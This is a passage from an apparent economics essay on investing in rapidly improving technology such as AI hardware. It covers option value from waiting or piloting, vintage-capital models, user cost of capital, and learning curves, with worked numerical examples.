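Its baseline sets today's frontier at 1, k at 0.8, I at 2, d at 0.2, ℓ at 0.4, p at 0.12 and δ at 0.95. Deploying with ρ at zero is then worth −0.25. If the firm expects the frontier to reach 1.8, a pilot is worth 0.117 and the threshold is (0.117 + 0.25) ÷ 0.76, or 48%. The same calculation for three rates of progress gives:

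| Expected frontier | Value of waiting | Value of a pilot | ρ needed to deploy now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.000 | −0.103 | 66% |
| 1.8 | 0.014 | 0.117 | 48% |
| 2.4 | 0.160 | 0.726 | 73% |

Moderate progress makes deployment easier to justify because an upgradable system can benefit from more improvements. But when progress is rapid, the value of the pilot rises even faster than the value of deployment, so deployment becomes harder to justify.

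In this baseline, the case against early deployment depends much more on pilots than on waiting. When the expected frontier is 1.8, a firm that simply waits has only about a 5% chance of ever deploying, so faster progress favours waiting over deploying only if ρ is below about 4%. At 2.4, this cut-off rises to only 28%. For pilots, the cut-off is 69% at 1.8. At 2.4 it exceeds 100%, so faster progress favours a pilot even over deploying a perfectly upgradable system.

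The baseline assumes that a firm learns twice as much from a pilot as from full deployment (0.4 against 0.2), although Tewari concedes that firms may learn more from full deployment. If the firm learns 0.2 from either, a pilot at an expected frontier of 1.8 is worth about −0.04, and a firm with a low ρ should just wait. At an expected frontier of 2.4, the pilot is still the better choice. The model also doesn't let an early deployer pay again for a better system, as the compulsive buyer does, and this omission matters more when progress is fast.

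Still, the idea of a threshold in ρ seems sound. A firm with a modular system commits itself to much less than one with a low ρ, though both might call themselves early adopters.

### Whether firms really wait

*Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared the theory with Canadian copper mines' decisions to add capacity. The theory explained both the timing and the size of the investments well. This is good evidence that firms can behave as if they value the option to wait, but it comes from mining, where obsolescence is not the main worry.

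Weiss's 1994 study, which Hoppe reviews, looked at printed circuit board manufacturers deciding whether to adopt surface-mount technology, a new production process. Uncertainty about further progress discouraged them from adopting the version on sale, as the theory predicts. Manufacturers with more skill and knowledge were also less inclined to adopt early. This fits a model in which firms that are better at gathering information gain more from waiting for it, and it counts against treating late adoption as a sign of ignorance.

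The most direct evidence for AI comes from *Awaiting the Prompt?*, a 2026 working paper by Gandhi and colleagues. According to *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Gandhi and colleagues found that firms whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They attribute the cut to uncertainty and the option to wait.

Share prices are evidence against the simpler explanation that these firms cut investment because their prospects had worsened. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) found that a portfolio that bet on firms with more exposed workforces and against firms with less exposed ones earned 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. The option to wait would produce this combination of higher value and lower investment. Replacing staff with AI might also produce it, since a firm with fewer staff may need fewer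 offices and less equipment, and Eisfeldt and colleagues did find support for such replacement in data on hiring and profits. The investment cut is therefore only suggestive evidence of deliberate waiting.

Any pause may also have been temporary. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measured firms' exposure to AI in September 2025 and their spending over three financial quarters ending between October 2025 and June 2026. Capital spending grew faster at firms with more exposure, after controls for industry and other characteristics, but research spending had no clear relationship to exposure. Both this result and the earlier one can hold, because the exposure measures differ and the periods are three years apart. Firms that waited in 2023 may have learned enough to invest by 2026. Or the later measure may pick out companies that sell AI or the equipment for it, which had different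 reasons to spend.

### Rivals

Most of these models assume the firm has no competitors, but a competitor can reduce the value of waiting. Suppose that in the $100 example, a rival would move first if the firm waited, reducing the good outcome from $180 to $140. Waiting would then be worth $18.18, slightly less than the $19.09 from buying now. Tewari accounts for competition by subtracting a fixed cost of delay from the value of waiting and of a pilot. In his baseline, with an expected frontier of 1.8, a cost of 0.1 lowers the ρ needed to deploy now from 48% to 35%. This assumes a loss from delay but doesn't explain how rivals would respond to one another.

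Models that include rivals' decisions give mixed results. Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, considered two firms that can each invest in a competing research project with uncertain returns. In one kind of outcome, competition reduces the value of the option and one firm invests before the other. In another, both firms wait longer than a single firm would.

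Rivals can lengthen delay because each firm can learn from another's adoption. In a model by Mariotti that Hoppe describes, the first adoption reveals the technology's quality to everyone, so each firm would prefer another to go first, and nobody may ever adopt. Hoppe's own model combines this effect with the advantage of being first. Firms race to adopt a technology that is very likely to succeed, but they wait if success is doubtful enough, and the second firm then does better. Even where being first is a strong advantage, a firm with one competitor may wait under uncertainty when a monopolist would have adopted, because competition leaves it with less profit to lose by waiting.

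## How growth models treat machines of different ages

The case for waiting concerns one buyer choosing when to buy, but an established firm has machines of many ages, as does every economy. Anyone who bought too early by the waiting rule still has the machine, and its future earnings depend on how it competes with newer ones. Growth theorists have studied this competition since the late 1950s using vintage-capital models.

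Robert Solow's best-known account of growth, from 1957, ignores vintages and treats all technical progress as disembodied, as if it improved old machines as much as new ones. Solow soon objected that this assumption makes all progress "something like time-and-motion study", which improves the organisation of work whatever the equipment (quoted in Greenwood and Jovanovic). In *Investment and Technical Progress* (1960), he therefore built a model in which all progress is embodied in new machines.

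### Adding up old and new machines

In the 1960 model, a machine built in year v is e^(gv) times as productive as one that cost the same in year 0. The economy's effective capital is the number of surviving machines, with each machine weighted by the productivity of its vintage:

K(t) = sum over all v of e^(gv) × N(v, t)

Here N(v, t) is the number of machines built in year v that still work in year t. Physical wear reduces N, but obsolescence does not reduce any term in the sum. An old machine keeps its original weight and becomes obsolete only because later machines have more weight.

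Suppose a firm spends the same amount in years 0, 5 and 10, and gets 100 machines each time. By year 10, half of the first batch and a quarter of the second have worn out. Measured in year-0 machines, the firm's effective capital is then:

| Year built | Machines still working | Effective capital if g is 4% | Effective capital if g is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 75 | 92 | 336 |
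| 10 | 100 | 149 | 2,009 |
| Total | 225 | 291 | 2,395 |

At 4%, the older batches still supply nearly half of the total, and the 225 machines are worth 195 new ones. At 30%, the newest batch supplies 84%, and the same 225 machines are worth only 119 new ones.

Machines of different ages can be added together because workers can move between them. Labour spreads across the vintages until an extra hour of work adds the same output on each, as it does in *Technology and the Theory of Vintage Aggregation*, a later paper that extends Solow's assumptions to individual machines. In Solow's model, a machine half as productive as the newest ends up with half as many workers and makes half as much, so it is equivalent to half a new machine. There is never a reason to scrap it, but its crew shrinks towards zero as better machines arrive.

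Greenwood and Jovanovic show that this works in a model with many separate plants only if doubling a plant's capital and labour exactly doubles its output, plants are equally efficient apart from their capital, and all new investment goes into plants of the latest vintage. The simple sum also treats vintages as perfect substitutes, an assumption that Jess Benhabib and Aldo Rustichini relaxed in 1991.

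### Machines that need a fixed crew

In Leif Johansen's 1959 model, the builder chooses how much labour a machine will need but cannot change it afterwards, so a loom built for one weaver always needs one. A 1966 model by Solow, James Tobin, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and Menahem Yaari removes the initial choice as well. In both models, an old machine needs as many workers as when it was new, but newer, more productive machines have pushed up their wages. Eventually its revenue no longer covers its running costs, and its owner retires it.

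The age at which this happens, the scrapping age, is easy to derive. Let the newest machine produce output worth 1 a year, and let it cost c a year to run a machine of any age. A machine of age a produces e^(−ga) as much as the newest, so it covers its running costs until

e^(−ga) = c

which gives a scrapping age of

ln(1/c) ÷ g

The purchase price does not appear in the formula, because the owner cannot recover it by switching the machine off.

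Running costs can also include things other than labour, such as electricity. A computer may use the same amount of electricity every year while newer computers push down the price of the work it does. Its revenue then falls while its costs stay the same, whereas the weaver's loom has steady revenue and rising costs. The two machines have equally long working lives if c and g are the same for both.

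| Running costs as a share of the newest machine's output (c) | g = 2% | g = 30% | g = 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25.5 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 0.2 | 80.5 years | 5.4 years | 3.5 years |

The scrapping age is inversely proportional to g and also depends heavily on c. With g at 30%, cutting running costs from 60% to 20% of the newest machine's output more than triples a machine's working life.

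For a single owner, c depends on technology and prices. It is high where wages or fuel make up most of the cost of production, and low where the machine itself does, since a new machine must earn enough above its running costs to repay the buyer. It also includes the value of anything scarce that the machine uses. If a data centre has no spare power, the cost of keeping an old chip running includes what a new one could earn with the same electricity.

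In the economy as a whole, c depends on how much people invest. If an economy has 100 workers, each running one machine, and builds four machines a year, it has only enough workers to run the machines built in the last 25 years. The oldest machine in use is therefore 25 years old, assuming negligible wear. Competition for workers raises the wage until this machine just breaks even. With g at 2%, c is then e^(−0.5), or 61%. If the economy builds five machines a year instead, the oldest machine in use is 20 years old and c rises to 67%. The extra investment raises wages and shortens the working life of machines, although technology is improving no faster than before.

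It can make sense to run a machine for much longer than 1/g. When g is 30%, 1/g is 3.3 years, but a machine with c of 0.2 stays in service for 5.4 years. In general, the scrapping age exceeds 1/g whenever c is below 0.37. This is consistent with the waiting rule, which applies only before the machine is bought. After that, the machine is worth running as long as it covers its running costs.

Upgrades lengthen a machine's life further. If they give it a share ρ of the improvement at the frontier, at no extra cost, its scrapping age is ln(1/c) ÷ [(1 − ρ)g]. Raising ρ from zero to one half increases the scrapping age from 5.4 years to 10.7.

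### What more saving does

Phelps (1962), in *The New View of Investment*, found that if technical progress arrives only in new machines (embodied progress), a country that saves and invests more grows faster only for a time. Studies in the 1950s had credited most growth to technical progress and little to capital, which made investment look rather unimportant. Embodied progress seemed to restore its importance, because a country that invests more should have newer machines and so might be expected to grow faster permanently.

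The long-run result takes two steps. Let α be the share of income that capital earns, and suppose that the labour force is constant and all progress is embodied. Output then grows at α times the growth rate of effective capital. In the long run, investment is a fixed share of output and each dollar of it buys g more every year, so effective capital grows at the growth rate of output plus g. Putting the two together,

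growth of output = αg ÷ (1 − α)

With α at 0.3 and g at 4%, output grows by 1.7% a year. The saving rate does not appear in the formula. A country that saves more ends up with more capital and a higher level of output, but its growth returns to 1.7%.

A jump in investment makes the average machine newer for a while. Suppose 10% of machines wear out each year and purchases grow by 2% a year, both compounded continuously. The average machine is then 8.3 years old. If purchases double and then resume their 2% growth from that higher level, the average age falls to 6.4 years within about six years. But the newly bought machines age too, and the average climbs back to 7.4 years after two decades and 8.2 after four.

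In the economy with 100 workers, the fall in age is permanent, because extra investment makes owners retire machines sooner. Going from four new machines a year to five cuts the average age from 12.5 years to 10 and raises output by 4.7%, but growth still returns to 2%. Even if every machine were brand new, output would be only 27% higher than with four new machines a year, a gain equal to 12 years of ordinary growth. This limit applies to an economy with a fixed number of workers, whereas a single firm that reinvests more than its rivals can hire workers away from them and keep gaining share for much longer.

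The growth accountant Edward Denison argued in 1964 that the embodiment of technical progress in new machines mattered little for American policy, because changing the average age of capital by a year would hardly change output. In Greenwood and Jovanovic's figures, equipment earns 17% of income and improves by 4% a year, so making it all a year newer would raise output once, by about 0.7%, which is small, as Denison argued. But if all equipment improved as fast as computers, at 46% a year, making it a year newer would raise output by nearly 8%.

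Phelps's conclusion also depends on the assumption that investment does not affect the pace of progress. Boucekkine, del Río and Licandro (1999) instead modeled progress as the result of learning by doing, and found that the split between embodied and disembodied progress then permanently changes growth. If a larger share is embodied, obsolescence makes investment more costly, and growth slows even as equipment prices fall faster. Their result implies that a rapid fall in equipment prices does not prove that the whole economy will grow faster.

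### Replacement waves

A fixed working life can make investment come in waves. If an economy buys twice the usual number of machines one year and retires each at 25, it has twice the usual number to replace 25 years later, and perhaps again 25 years after that. Growth theorists in the 1960s expected vintage models to produce these replacement echoes. According to *Replacement echoes in the vintage capital growth model* (Boucekkine, Germain and Licandro, 1997), work on them stopped after Solow and his co-authors showed in 1966 that the echoes should die out.

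Boucekkine and colleagues argue that this result has nothing to do with vintages. A standard Solow growth model assumes that people save a constant share of their income, so investment follows total output, which changes little when a large batch of the oldest, least productive machines reaches retirement. The economy buys about as many new machines as in any other year, and owners keep some old ones slightly longer to employ the remaining workers. The original burst of buying gradually disappears. If firms instead replace machines one for one as they retire, the burst comes back.

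With g at 30% and c at 0.2, an echo would arrive after 5.4 years instead of 25. It would be sharp only if g stayed steady, because any change in g also changes when the machines retire.

### How much growth comes from better machines

Research on vintage models collapsed in the late 1960s, partly because the models were technically difficult and partly because of a controversy over whether embodiment mattered. In *Vintage Capital Growth Theory*, Boucekkine, de la Croix and Licandro attribute its revival in the 1990s partly to new data that allowed a different approach to growth accounting. The resulting estimates differ widely.

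Hulten (1992), in *Growth Accounting When Technical Change Is Embodied in Capital*, attributed about 20% of residual growth (output growth not explained by growth in measured inputs) to embodied progress. Hulten's working paper on the same research covers American manufacturing from 1949 to 1983 and gives 20% as an upper figure. By contrast, Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell credited embodied progress with most of American growth in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (1997).

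Greenwood and Jovanovic repeated the second calculation for the post-war period and attributed 63% of growth to better equipment. They assumed that only equipment improved, at 4% a year, and that equipment received 17% of income and structures, such as buildings, 13%. Better equipment then contributes 0.17 × 4% ÷ 0.70, or about 0.97 percentage points a year. Disembodied progress, which they estimated at 0.38% a year, contributes 0.38% ÷ 0.70, or 0.54 points, which is 35% of growth. Dividing by 0.70 accounts for the extra investment that higher output makes possible.

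The two sides measure shares of different things, but this explains little of the gap. Excluding the knock-on investment, better equipment contributes 0.68 points directly and disembodied progress 0.38, so the embodied share of technical progress is still 64%. Assumptions about equipment quality also explain little of the disagreement between the original papers. *Quantifying Embodied Technological Change* reports that Hulten and the team of Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell both relied on an estimate that equipment improved by about 3% a year between 1954 and 1990.

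A larger difference lies in how they count new equipment. Greenwood and Jovanovic describe it in a footnote. Leaving out structures, and writing q for the quality of equipment that a dollar buys, the two rules are:

Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell: consumption + spending on equipment = output

Hulten: consumption + q × spending on equipment = output

Hulten's rule counts a better machine as more output as soon as the factory makes it, so it measures equipment output as q × spending. New equipment adds the same amount to effective capital. Taken literally, the rule means that a unit of effective capital always costs one unit of consumption, however much machines improve, and that q has no separate effect on growth. That is hard to reconcile with equipment prices that fell by about 4% a year relative to consumer goods. The other rule seems better for an investor who wants to know what a dollar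 given up today will buy.

Even so, the 63% figure is uncertain because it depends on the estimated rate of equipment improvement. If equipment improved by 3% a year instead of 4%, and total growth were the same, disembodied progress would account for more of the growth and the embodied share would fall to about half. The estimated rate also depends on the price index. Fast-improving equipment such as computers has a short life, so it makes up a larger share of yearly purchases than of the equipment in use. An index weighted by purchases therefore gives a higher rate of improvement than one weighted by the existing stock.

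*The new view of growth and business cycles*, a 1999 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports that equipment prices tend to fall fastest when the economy and investment are growing quickly. This supports the view that falling prices reflect technology, since stronger demand by itself would push prices up.

In Lee's model of an economy with equipment and structures, equipment adds 1.32 percentage points a year to American growth, while structures subtract 0.50.

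The basic vintage model has a more serious problem with timing. Productivity growth slowed sharply after 1973, while equipment kept improving. Correcting the capital stock for quality makes the slowdown look worse, because output grew slowly despite even faster growth in effective capital. Greenwood and Jovanovic could reproduce a slowdown by adding the time that plants take to adopt a new technology and learn to use it. When they raised g from 3.5% to 5%, productivity at first fell below its old path and took about 30 years to catch up. They partly chose the figures for learning and adoption themselves, so the result shows only that the explanation is possible. It does suggest that a higher g can take decades to raise output.

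### Earning money behind the frontier

Old equipment often stays in use long after something better is available. The first American diesel locomotive entered service in 1925, but diesels did not make up half of the locomotives in use until about 1951. Factories were slow to adopt electricity in the early 1900s partly because their water and steam equipment still worked. According to the economic historian Paul David, whose work Greenwood and Jovanovic cite, industries that were expanding quickly, such as tobacco and fabricated metals, adopted it first. They were buying a lot of new equipment anyway, while a factory with a working steam engine had to compare the full cost of an electric system with only the running costs of its existing equipment.

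Much of the productivity difference between plants probably comes from something other than the age of their machines, and buying the newest ones would not remove it. Greenwood and Jovanovic report that the best plants in an industry can be two or three times as productive as the average one. In the fixed-crew model with c at 0.6 and g at 2%, the newest machine is only 28% more productive than the average, and even the oldest one still in use produces 60% as much as the newest. Hulten's estimate for equipment in American manufacturing is similar, with best practice up to 23% above the average.

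Faster progress makes a machine's earnings fall much more quickly, but they do not disappear at once. Suppose g is 30%, and a computer brings in $100 a year when new and costs $20 a year to run. It does the same work throughout its life, but the price of that work falls.

| Age | Yearly revenue | Left after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| New | $100 | $80 |
| 1 year | $74 | $54 |
| 2 years | $55 | $35 |
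| 3 years | $41 | $21 |
| 4 years | $30 | $10 |
| 5 years | $22 | $2 |

Over its 5.4-year life, the computer earns about $159 after running costs, with 42% of that coming in the first year and 69% in the first two. By the third year, the purchase price would buy a computer almost two and a half times as good, but the owner is still better off running the old one and can put its earnings towards a newer machine. If the owner paid less than $159, the purchase makes a profit before interest.

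## The view that foreseen obsolescence is already in the price

The computer that earns $159 over its working life is worth less than that when bought, because the money arrives over more than five years. At an interest rate of 10%, it is worth about $138. A buyer who pays $138 earns that same 10% a year, even though the computer ends up worthless. The second position extends this to early investors as a group. If they foresee obsolescence, they buy only when a machine's early earnings are high enough to make up for it, so they lose nothing by being early.

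### What a dollar of capital has to earn

Dale Jorgenson put the argument into a formula in 1963, and in 1967 Robert Hall and Jorgenson used it to study how taxes affect investment. A set of lecture notes, *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment*, derives it from a choice between two uses of the same money. An investor can put a dollar in the bank at an interest rate r, or buy a dollar's worth of machinery, rent it out and sell it later. The machinery loses value at a yearly rate δ (delta) through physical depreciation, and at a further rate g because new machines do the same work for less. The two choices pay equally well if

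rental − δ − g = r

so the rental has to be

r + δ + g

This is the user cost of a dollar of capital. If r is 10%, δ is 5% and g is 30%, it is 45 cents, made up of 10 cents for interest, 5 for wear and 30 for obsolescence. For a firm that uses its own machines, the rental is what it would otherwise pay to hire them.

The 45 cents is a yearly rate at the moment of purchase. The rental falls as the machine ages, so a $100 machine takes in about $38 in its first year.

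| Year | Rental received | Value at end of year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $38 | $70 |
| 2 | $27 | $50 |
| 3 | $19 | $35 |
| 4 | $13 | $25 |
| 5 | $9 | $17 |

The rentals over the machine's life, discounted at 10%, add up to exactly $100. Jorgenson (1967) derives the same formula from this equality between a machine's price and its discounted future services in *The Theory of Investment Behavior*.

The lecture notes then assume constant machine prices, which removes g. This assumption makes little difference for ordinary American equipment, where g is about 4%, because it lowers the required rental only from 19 cents to 15. In the fast-moving example, it lowers the rental from 45 cents to 15, and a buyer who accepted 15 cents would lose 20% a year.

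Running costs raise the starting profit a computer needs, because profit then falls faster than revenue and stops at the scrapping age. Whelan notes in *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity* that expected retirement affects how fast computers lose value beforehand. The $138 computer has no physical wear, so r + g would suggest a starting profit of 40 cents per dollar, but it needs 58 cents after running costs.

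Other parts of an installation may need to earn much less. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) adds the failure and obsolescence rates of computing hardware together, as the formula does. It calculates that replacing only the computing cartridges every four years would require a tenth of the launch mass of replacing whole units. If half of a ground-based data centre's cost goes on chips with a user cost of 45 cents, and half on buildings and power equipment that wear at 5% and do not become obsolete, the average dollar has to earn 30 cents.

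### Buying now or later

Buyers can also use user cost to decide whether to wait. Suppose a $100 machine would earn rental at a rate of $30 a year. A buyer who waits gives up that rental but saves $10 a year in interest, $5 in wear and $30 on the price of the machine, or $45 in all. Each month of waiting is therefore worth about $1.25. At a rental of $60, each month of waiting would cost $1.25. The buyer should buy now if the first-year rental exceeds 45 cents per dollar of the machine's price, and otherwise wait.

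A machine can fail this test and still be profitable. Suppose a firm has work that is worth $30 a year to it, however cheap computing becomes. A machine that does this work costs $100 and is worth $200 to the firm after allowing for wear and interest. But the firm does better to wait about 16 months, until the price has fallen to $67 and $30 a year is 45% of it. Arrow (1966) makes the general point in *Optimal Capital Policy with Irreversible Investment* that buying now may be better than never buying but worse than buying later.

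Arrow calls the rule myopic because the buyer needs to forecast only the near-term change in machine prices. A buyer who can resell a machine at the market price can use it briefly and then sell it, so technology and demand ten years from now do not affect today's decision.

The waiting rule for a project with a deadline is a version of the same test. A machine that doesn't wear and has L years left to run does 1/L of its remaining work each year, and this fraction replaces the rental in the test. Buying now passes if 1/L exceeds r + g, that is, if L is shorter than 1/(r + g), the limit found earlier.

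Planners of roads and dams use a similar test. PPIAF's *Planning and policy making*, part of a toolkit for highways, recommends using the first-year rate of return to choose when to start a project. Jenkins, Kuo and Harberger (2011), in *Scale, Timing, Length and Inter-Dependencies in Project Selection*, advise postponing a project if a year's interest on its cost exceeds the first year's benefits plus the expected rise in cost. An expected fall in cost favours postponing. By the same reasoning, they advise keeping a project running while its yearly benefits exceed the interest on its scrap value plus any fall in that value. By this standard, an old machine that would sell for $50 has to earn at a rate of $22.50 a year to be worth keeping.

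Whether businesses calculate this way is less certain. Jorgenson acknowledges surveys of businessmen that suggested such calculations hardly mattered, but accepts another economist's judgement that the data were too defective to rely on. Jan Tinbergen's tests from the 1930s give the view more support. According to Jorgenson, they showed that the price of machines, the change in that price and the interest rate all had substantial effects on investment.

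### Why neither early nor late buyers win

The first-year test takes the rental as given, but the rental depends on how many machines other people have bought. Suppose users spend a fixed total on renting machines, and the rental is 45 cents when capacity is normal. If many buyers wait and capacity is 20% below normal, the rental rises to 56 cents. After 35 cents for wear and obsolescence, a new machine earns 21% a year, so buying now pays. If too many people buy and capacity is 20% above normal, the rental falls to 37.5 cents and a new machine earns only 2.5%. Buyers then wait until the rental recovers.

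In a competitive market with correct expectations, this continues until the marginal buyer, who only just finds it worth buying, earns r. The same is true at every later date. With g at 30%, a dollar buys 35% more capability after a year, but each unit of capability rents for 26% less, so a dollar of new machinery still brings in 45 cents and the benefit of progress goes to the users. If everyone expected g to be 60% instead, buyers would require 75 cents, and normal capacity would be 40% smaller.

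An investor who keeps buying the newest vintage also earns r. Out of each 45 cents of rental, 35 cents replace the value the machines lose and 10 cents are gain. Someone who starts with $100 of machines and spends all the rental on new ones has $272 after ten years, only $3 of it in the original machines. Another investor who leaves $100 in the bank at 10% for nine years and then buys machines also has $272 after ten. Wear alone would have left the first investor's original machines worth $61, and obsolescence has removed 95% of that. The two investors are still level because rentals covered the loss as it happened.

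An owner who spends only the 10 cents of real gain still has $100, which can buy 35% more capability each year, but one who treats the whole rental as income and spends 20 cents of it gets 10% poorer each year. *Capital growth since the 19th century* (2026) argues similarly that whole economies paid for new technology, such as cars in place of buggies, entirely out of the depreciation of the old.

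If this view is right, the timing of purchases does not affect who gains wealth, but the reinvestment rate still does. The two decisions are separate in Jorgenson's model, where owners who differ in how they want to spread their consumption over time choose the same production plan.

The result applies only to the marginal buyer. A firm with an unusually valuable use for a machine may earn 80 cents per dollar and should buy at once, while a firm that would earn 30 cents should wait.

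Some evidence suggests that returns adjust as the theory requires. A study from the Institute for Policy Innovation, an American free-market institute, found that over forty years, when the return on new capital changed, investment adjusted until the return was back at about 3.4% after taxes, depreciation and inflation, usually within five years. But with g at 30%, a machine loses 78% of its value to obsolescence alone in five years, so a correction that slow would come too late for most owners.

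Direct tests are difficult because most owners use their own capital and, as *The Measurement of Capital* points out, nobody normally observes the implicit rent. The encyclopedia entry *User cost* explains that economists often estimate this rent with Hall and Jorgenson's model. The model assumes that rentals cover user cost, so its estimates cannot test that assumption. Actual rental prices, such as those for AI chips, are better evidence.

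### Surprises

Suppose one investor has a fleet of machines worth $100 and another has $100 in cash. An unexpected advance then halves the price of machines that can do the same work. The fleet is now worth about $50, because a buyer could get equivalent new machines for that much, while the cash buys twice as much as before. Even if both investors earn 10% a year from then on, the owner of the fleet never catches up. If an unexpected shortage instead doubles the price of machines, the fleet is worth about $200 and the cash buys half as much.

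Depreciation in national accounts covers only normal obsolescence. Under the European rules of 1995, unforeseen obsolescence from improved technology goes into a separate entry, *Other Volume Changes in Non-Financial Assets N.E.C. (K.9)*. Published depreciation could therefore look normal in a year when owners lost half their wealth to a breakthrough.

Buyers can allow for a breakthrough without knowing its date. If they correctly believe each year brings a 20% chance of an advance that halves the value of their machines, the expected loss adds 10 cents to user cost, so they require 55 cents. They earn 20% a year until the advance comes, then take a large loss, for an average return of 10%. Early buyers gain or lose on average only if they misjudge the odds, although any single buyer can be lucky or unlucky.

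News about the rate of progress can also hurt owners before any better machine exists. Suppose everyone learns that g will be 60% from now on instead of 30%. New buyers want a rental of 75 cents, but existing capacity cannot shrink overnight, so the rental stays near 45 cents and buying stops. If total spending on rentals is constant, buying resumes after about nine months, when new machines have become cheap enough. Existing machines lose about 11% of their value on the day of the news, much less than the 50% they would lose if prices suddenly halved, because the higher rate takes time to lower prices.

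### Machines without a resale market

Arrow's rule relies on resale, but installation costs and specialised equipment can make resale prices much lower than purchase prices. So Arrow also worked out the extreme case in which the firm can never resell.

If the firm knows that demand will dip, it stops buying before the peak, even though one more machine would still pass the first-year test. If machines don't wear out, it then keeps the same capacity until demand has recovered. The last machine it bought earns more than its user cost at first and less during the dip. At the best stopping point, the early excess equals the later shortfall in present value, so the firm still earns r on that machine. A firm whose need for capacity never falls faster than its machines wear out has no reason to sell, so the lack of a resale market does not affect it.

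Lapeyre and Quinet (2017) show that a first-year test still works when benefits and costs fluctuate unpredictably, but the required ratio of benefit to cost then depends on the trends and variances of both. They describe their assumption of linear trends as crude.

The earlier option formula shows how large the effect could be for a single buyer who cannot resell. If rentals and machine prices both fall at 30% a year on average, the formula applies with *a* = 0 and *r* replaced by *r* + *g*. Rental volatility of 20% a year then raises the required first-year rental from 45 cents to about 56 cents, and volatility of 40% raises it to about 70 cents.

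In a competitive industry, the higher threshold need not mean higher average returns. Rivals buy when the rental reaches the threshold, which limits gains in good years, while owners still earn low rentals in bad years. Leahy (1993) showed in *Investment in Competitive Equilibrium* that the investment rule for a lone firm facing given prices can remain optimal when prices respond to other firms' investment.

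### Market power and mistaken expectations

A firm that owns much of an industry's capacity has to consider how much another machine would lower the rental on those it already has. Suppose it owns half the capacity, and each 1% increase in total capacity lowers rentals by 0.5%. An extra machine then adds only three-quarters of its own rental to the firm's income. Expanding is not worthwhile until the rental reaches 60 cents, and at that rental the firm's existing machines earn 25% a year instead of 10%. It can keep earning this only if competitors cannot add capacity.

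Sellers can have market power too. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies an argument from the economist Ronald Coase to the chips used for AI. In this argument, a buyer who values a chip highly knows that a monopolist will later cut the price to reach buyers who value it less. If buyers foresee the cuts, they can include them in g. But the paper reports that the dominant seller had gross margins near 75% as of 2024. At that margin, a chip that sells for $100 costs about $25 to make, so unexpected competition could halve both the price of new chips and the value of existing ones without any technical advance.

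*Capital growth since the 19th century* argues that sellers have a reason to avoid such shocks because customers who suffer unexpected losses have less to spend on new machines. Sellers would therefore introduce new technology as fast as the old technology depreciates. This is plausible for a monopolist selling repeatedly to the same customers, but much less so for a new competitor, which has good reason to make another company's machines obsolete.

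The equilibrium also depends on correct expectations, which markets do not guarantee. Shell and Stiglitz (1967) found that futures markets extending indefinitely would keep their model economy stable. With only a market for used capital, today's prices could rest on expectations that turned out to be wrong. Biswas (1972) showed that Arrow's myopic rule can also fail when firms cannot move capital between industries and assume that current conditions will persist.

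Each percentage point of error in forecasting g changes the return by one point. If buyers expect 30% and bid the rental down to 45 cents, but g turns out to be 50%, they lose 10% a year while money in the bank earns 10%. If they expect 50% and g turns out to be 30%, the rental is 65 cents and they earn 30%. Early buyers can therefore do well when progress is very fast, if most people expected it to be faster.

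## The case for building early

The arguments for waiting and for fair pricing both take g, the rate of frontier improvement, as given. But if progress comes from building, it could stop when everyone waits. Even if progress continues, those who wait may lose the market to a rival or fall too far behind to catch up.

### Progress that comes from building

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright published a rule for the labour needed to build an airframe. According to Geanakoplos in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, the hours needed for the Nth airframe fall in proportion to N^(−1/3), so each doubling of N cuts them by about 21%. *Revisiting the Flying Fortress Learning Curve* points out that Wright's graphs put the aeroplane's place in the production sequence on the horizontal axis, where economists would normally put output per month or year. On this view,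 a factory can keep reducing its costs even if it never expands.

Wright's law, in the general form that *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) uses, applies the same idea to any technology:

cost of the Nth unit = cost of the first unit × N^(−w)

Each doubling of N multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so a 20% fall with each doubling means w is 0.322. Suppose an industry has built 1,000 machines, the latest of which cost $100, and continues to make 1,000 a year.

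| Years from now | Machines built so far | Cost of the next machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $100 |
| 1 | 2,000 | $80 |
| 3 | 4,000 | $64 |
| 7 | 8,000 | $51 |
| 15 | 16,000 | $41 |

Progress slows because each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. In general, g is w times the growth rate of cumulative output, so it falls from 32% a year at the start of the table to 2% at the end. To hold g at 46%, the industry would have to more than quadruple its cumulative output every year. If all buyers wait for a better machine, it never arrives, because cumulative output stays at 1,000 and the price stays at $100.

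Arrow (1962), in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, built a theory of growth on this idea, measuring experience by total past investment. Arrow called projecting progress as a trend over time "basically a confession of ignorance". According to Geanakoplos, Arrow also concluded that people learn from solving new problems, not from repetition. An industry that keeps making the same machine may therefore run out of things to learn.

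An early buyer pays for learning by doing, but most of the benefit can go to other buyers. Suppose a firm in the same industry spends $1,000 on ten machines now, which raises cumulative output by 1% and lowers the price by 32 cents. If buyers then purchase 1,000 machines at the lower price, they save $320 in total, but the firm saves only $3.20 if it buys ten of them. The other 99% of the saving goes to other buyers. Every buyer would therefore prefer the others to buy first, which is the free-rider problem of waiting.

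The problem partly corrects itself, because progress slows as more people wait. Suppose g is 46% when everyone buys, and is proportional to the share of buyers who don't wait. For a project with a deadline four years away, waiting is worthwhile only while g is above 25%, which is no longer true once about 46% of buyers are waiting.

A manufacturer can capture more of the benefit than a buyer can if it keeps what it learns to itself. On the 20% curve, a manufacturer that has built 16 times as many machines as a newcomer has costs 41% as high. If the lessons spread freely, it loses this advantage. The evidence on how far they spread varies by industry. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) reports that Irwin and Klenow found strong spillovers between makers of memory chips, even across borders, while another team found only mild ones between shipyards.

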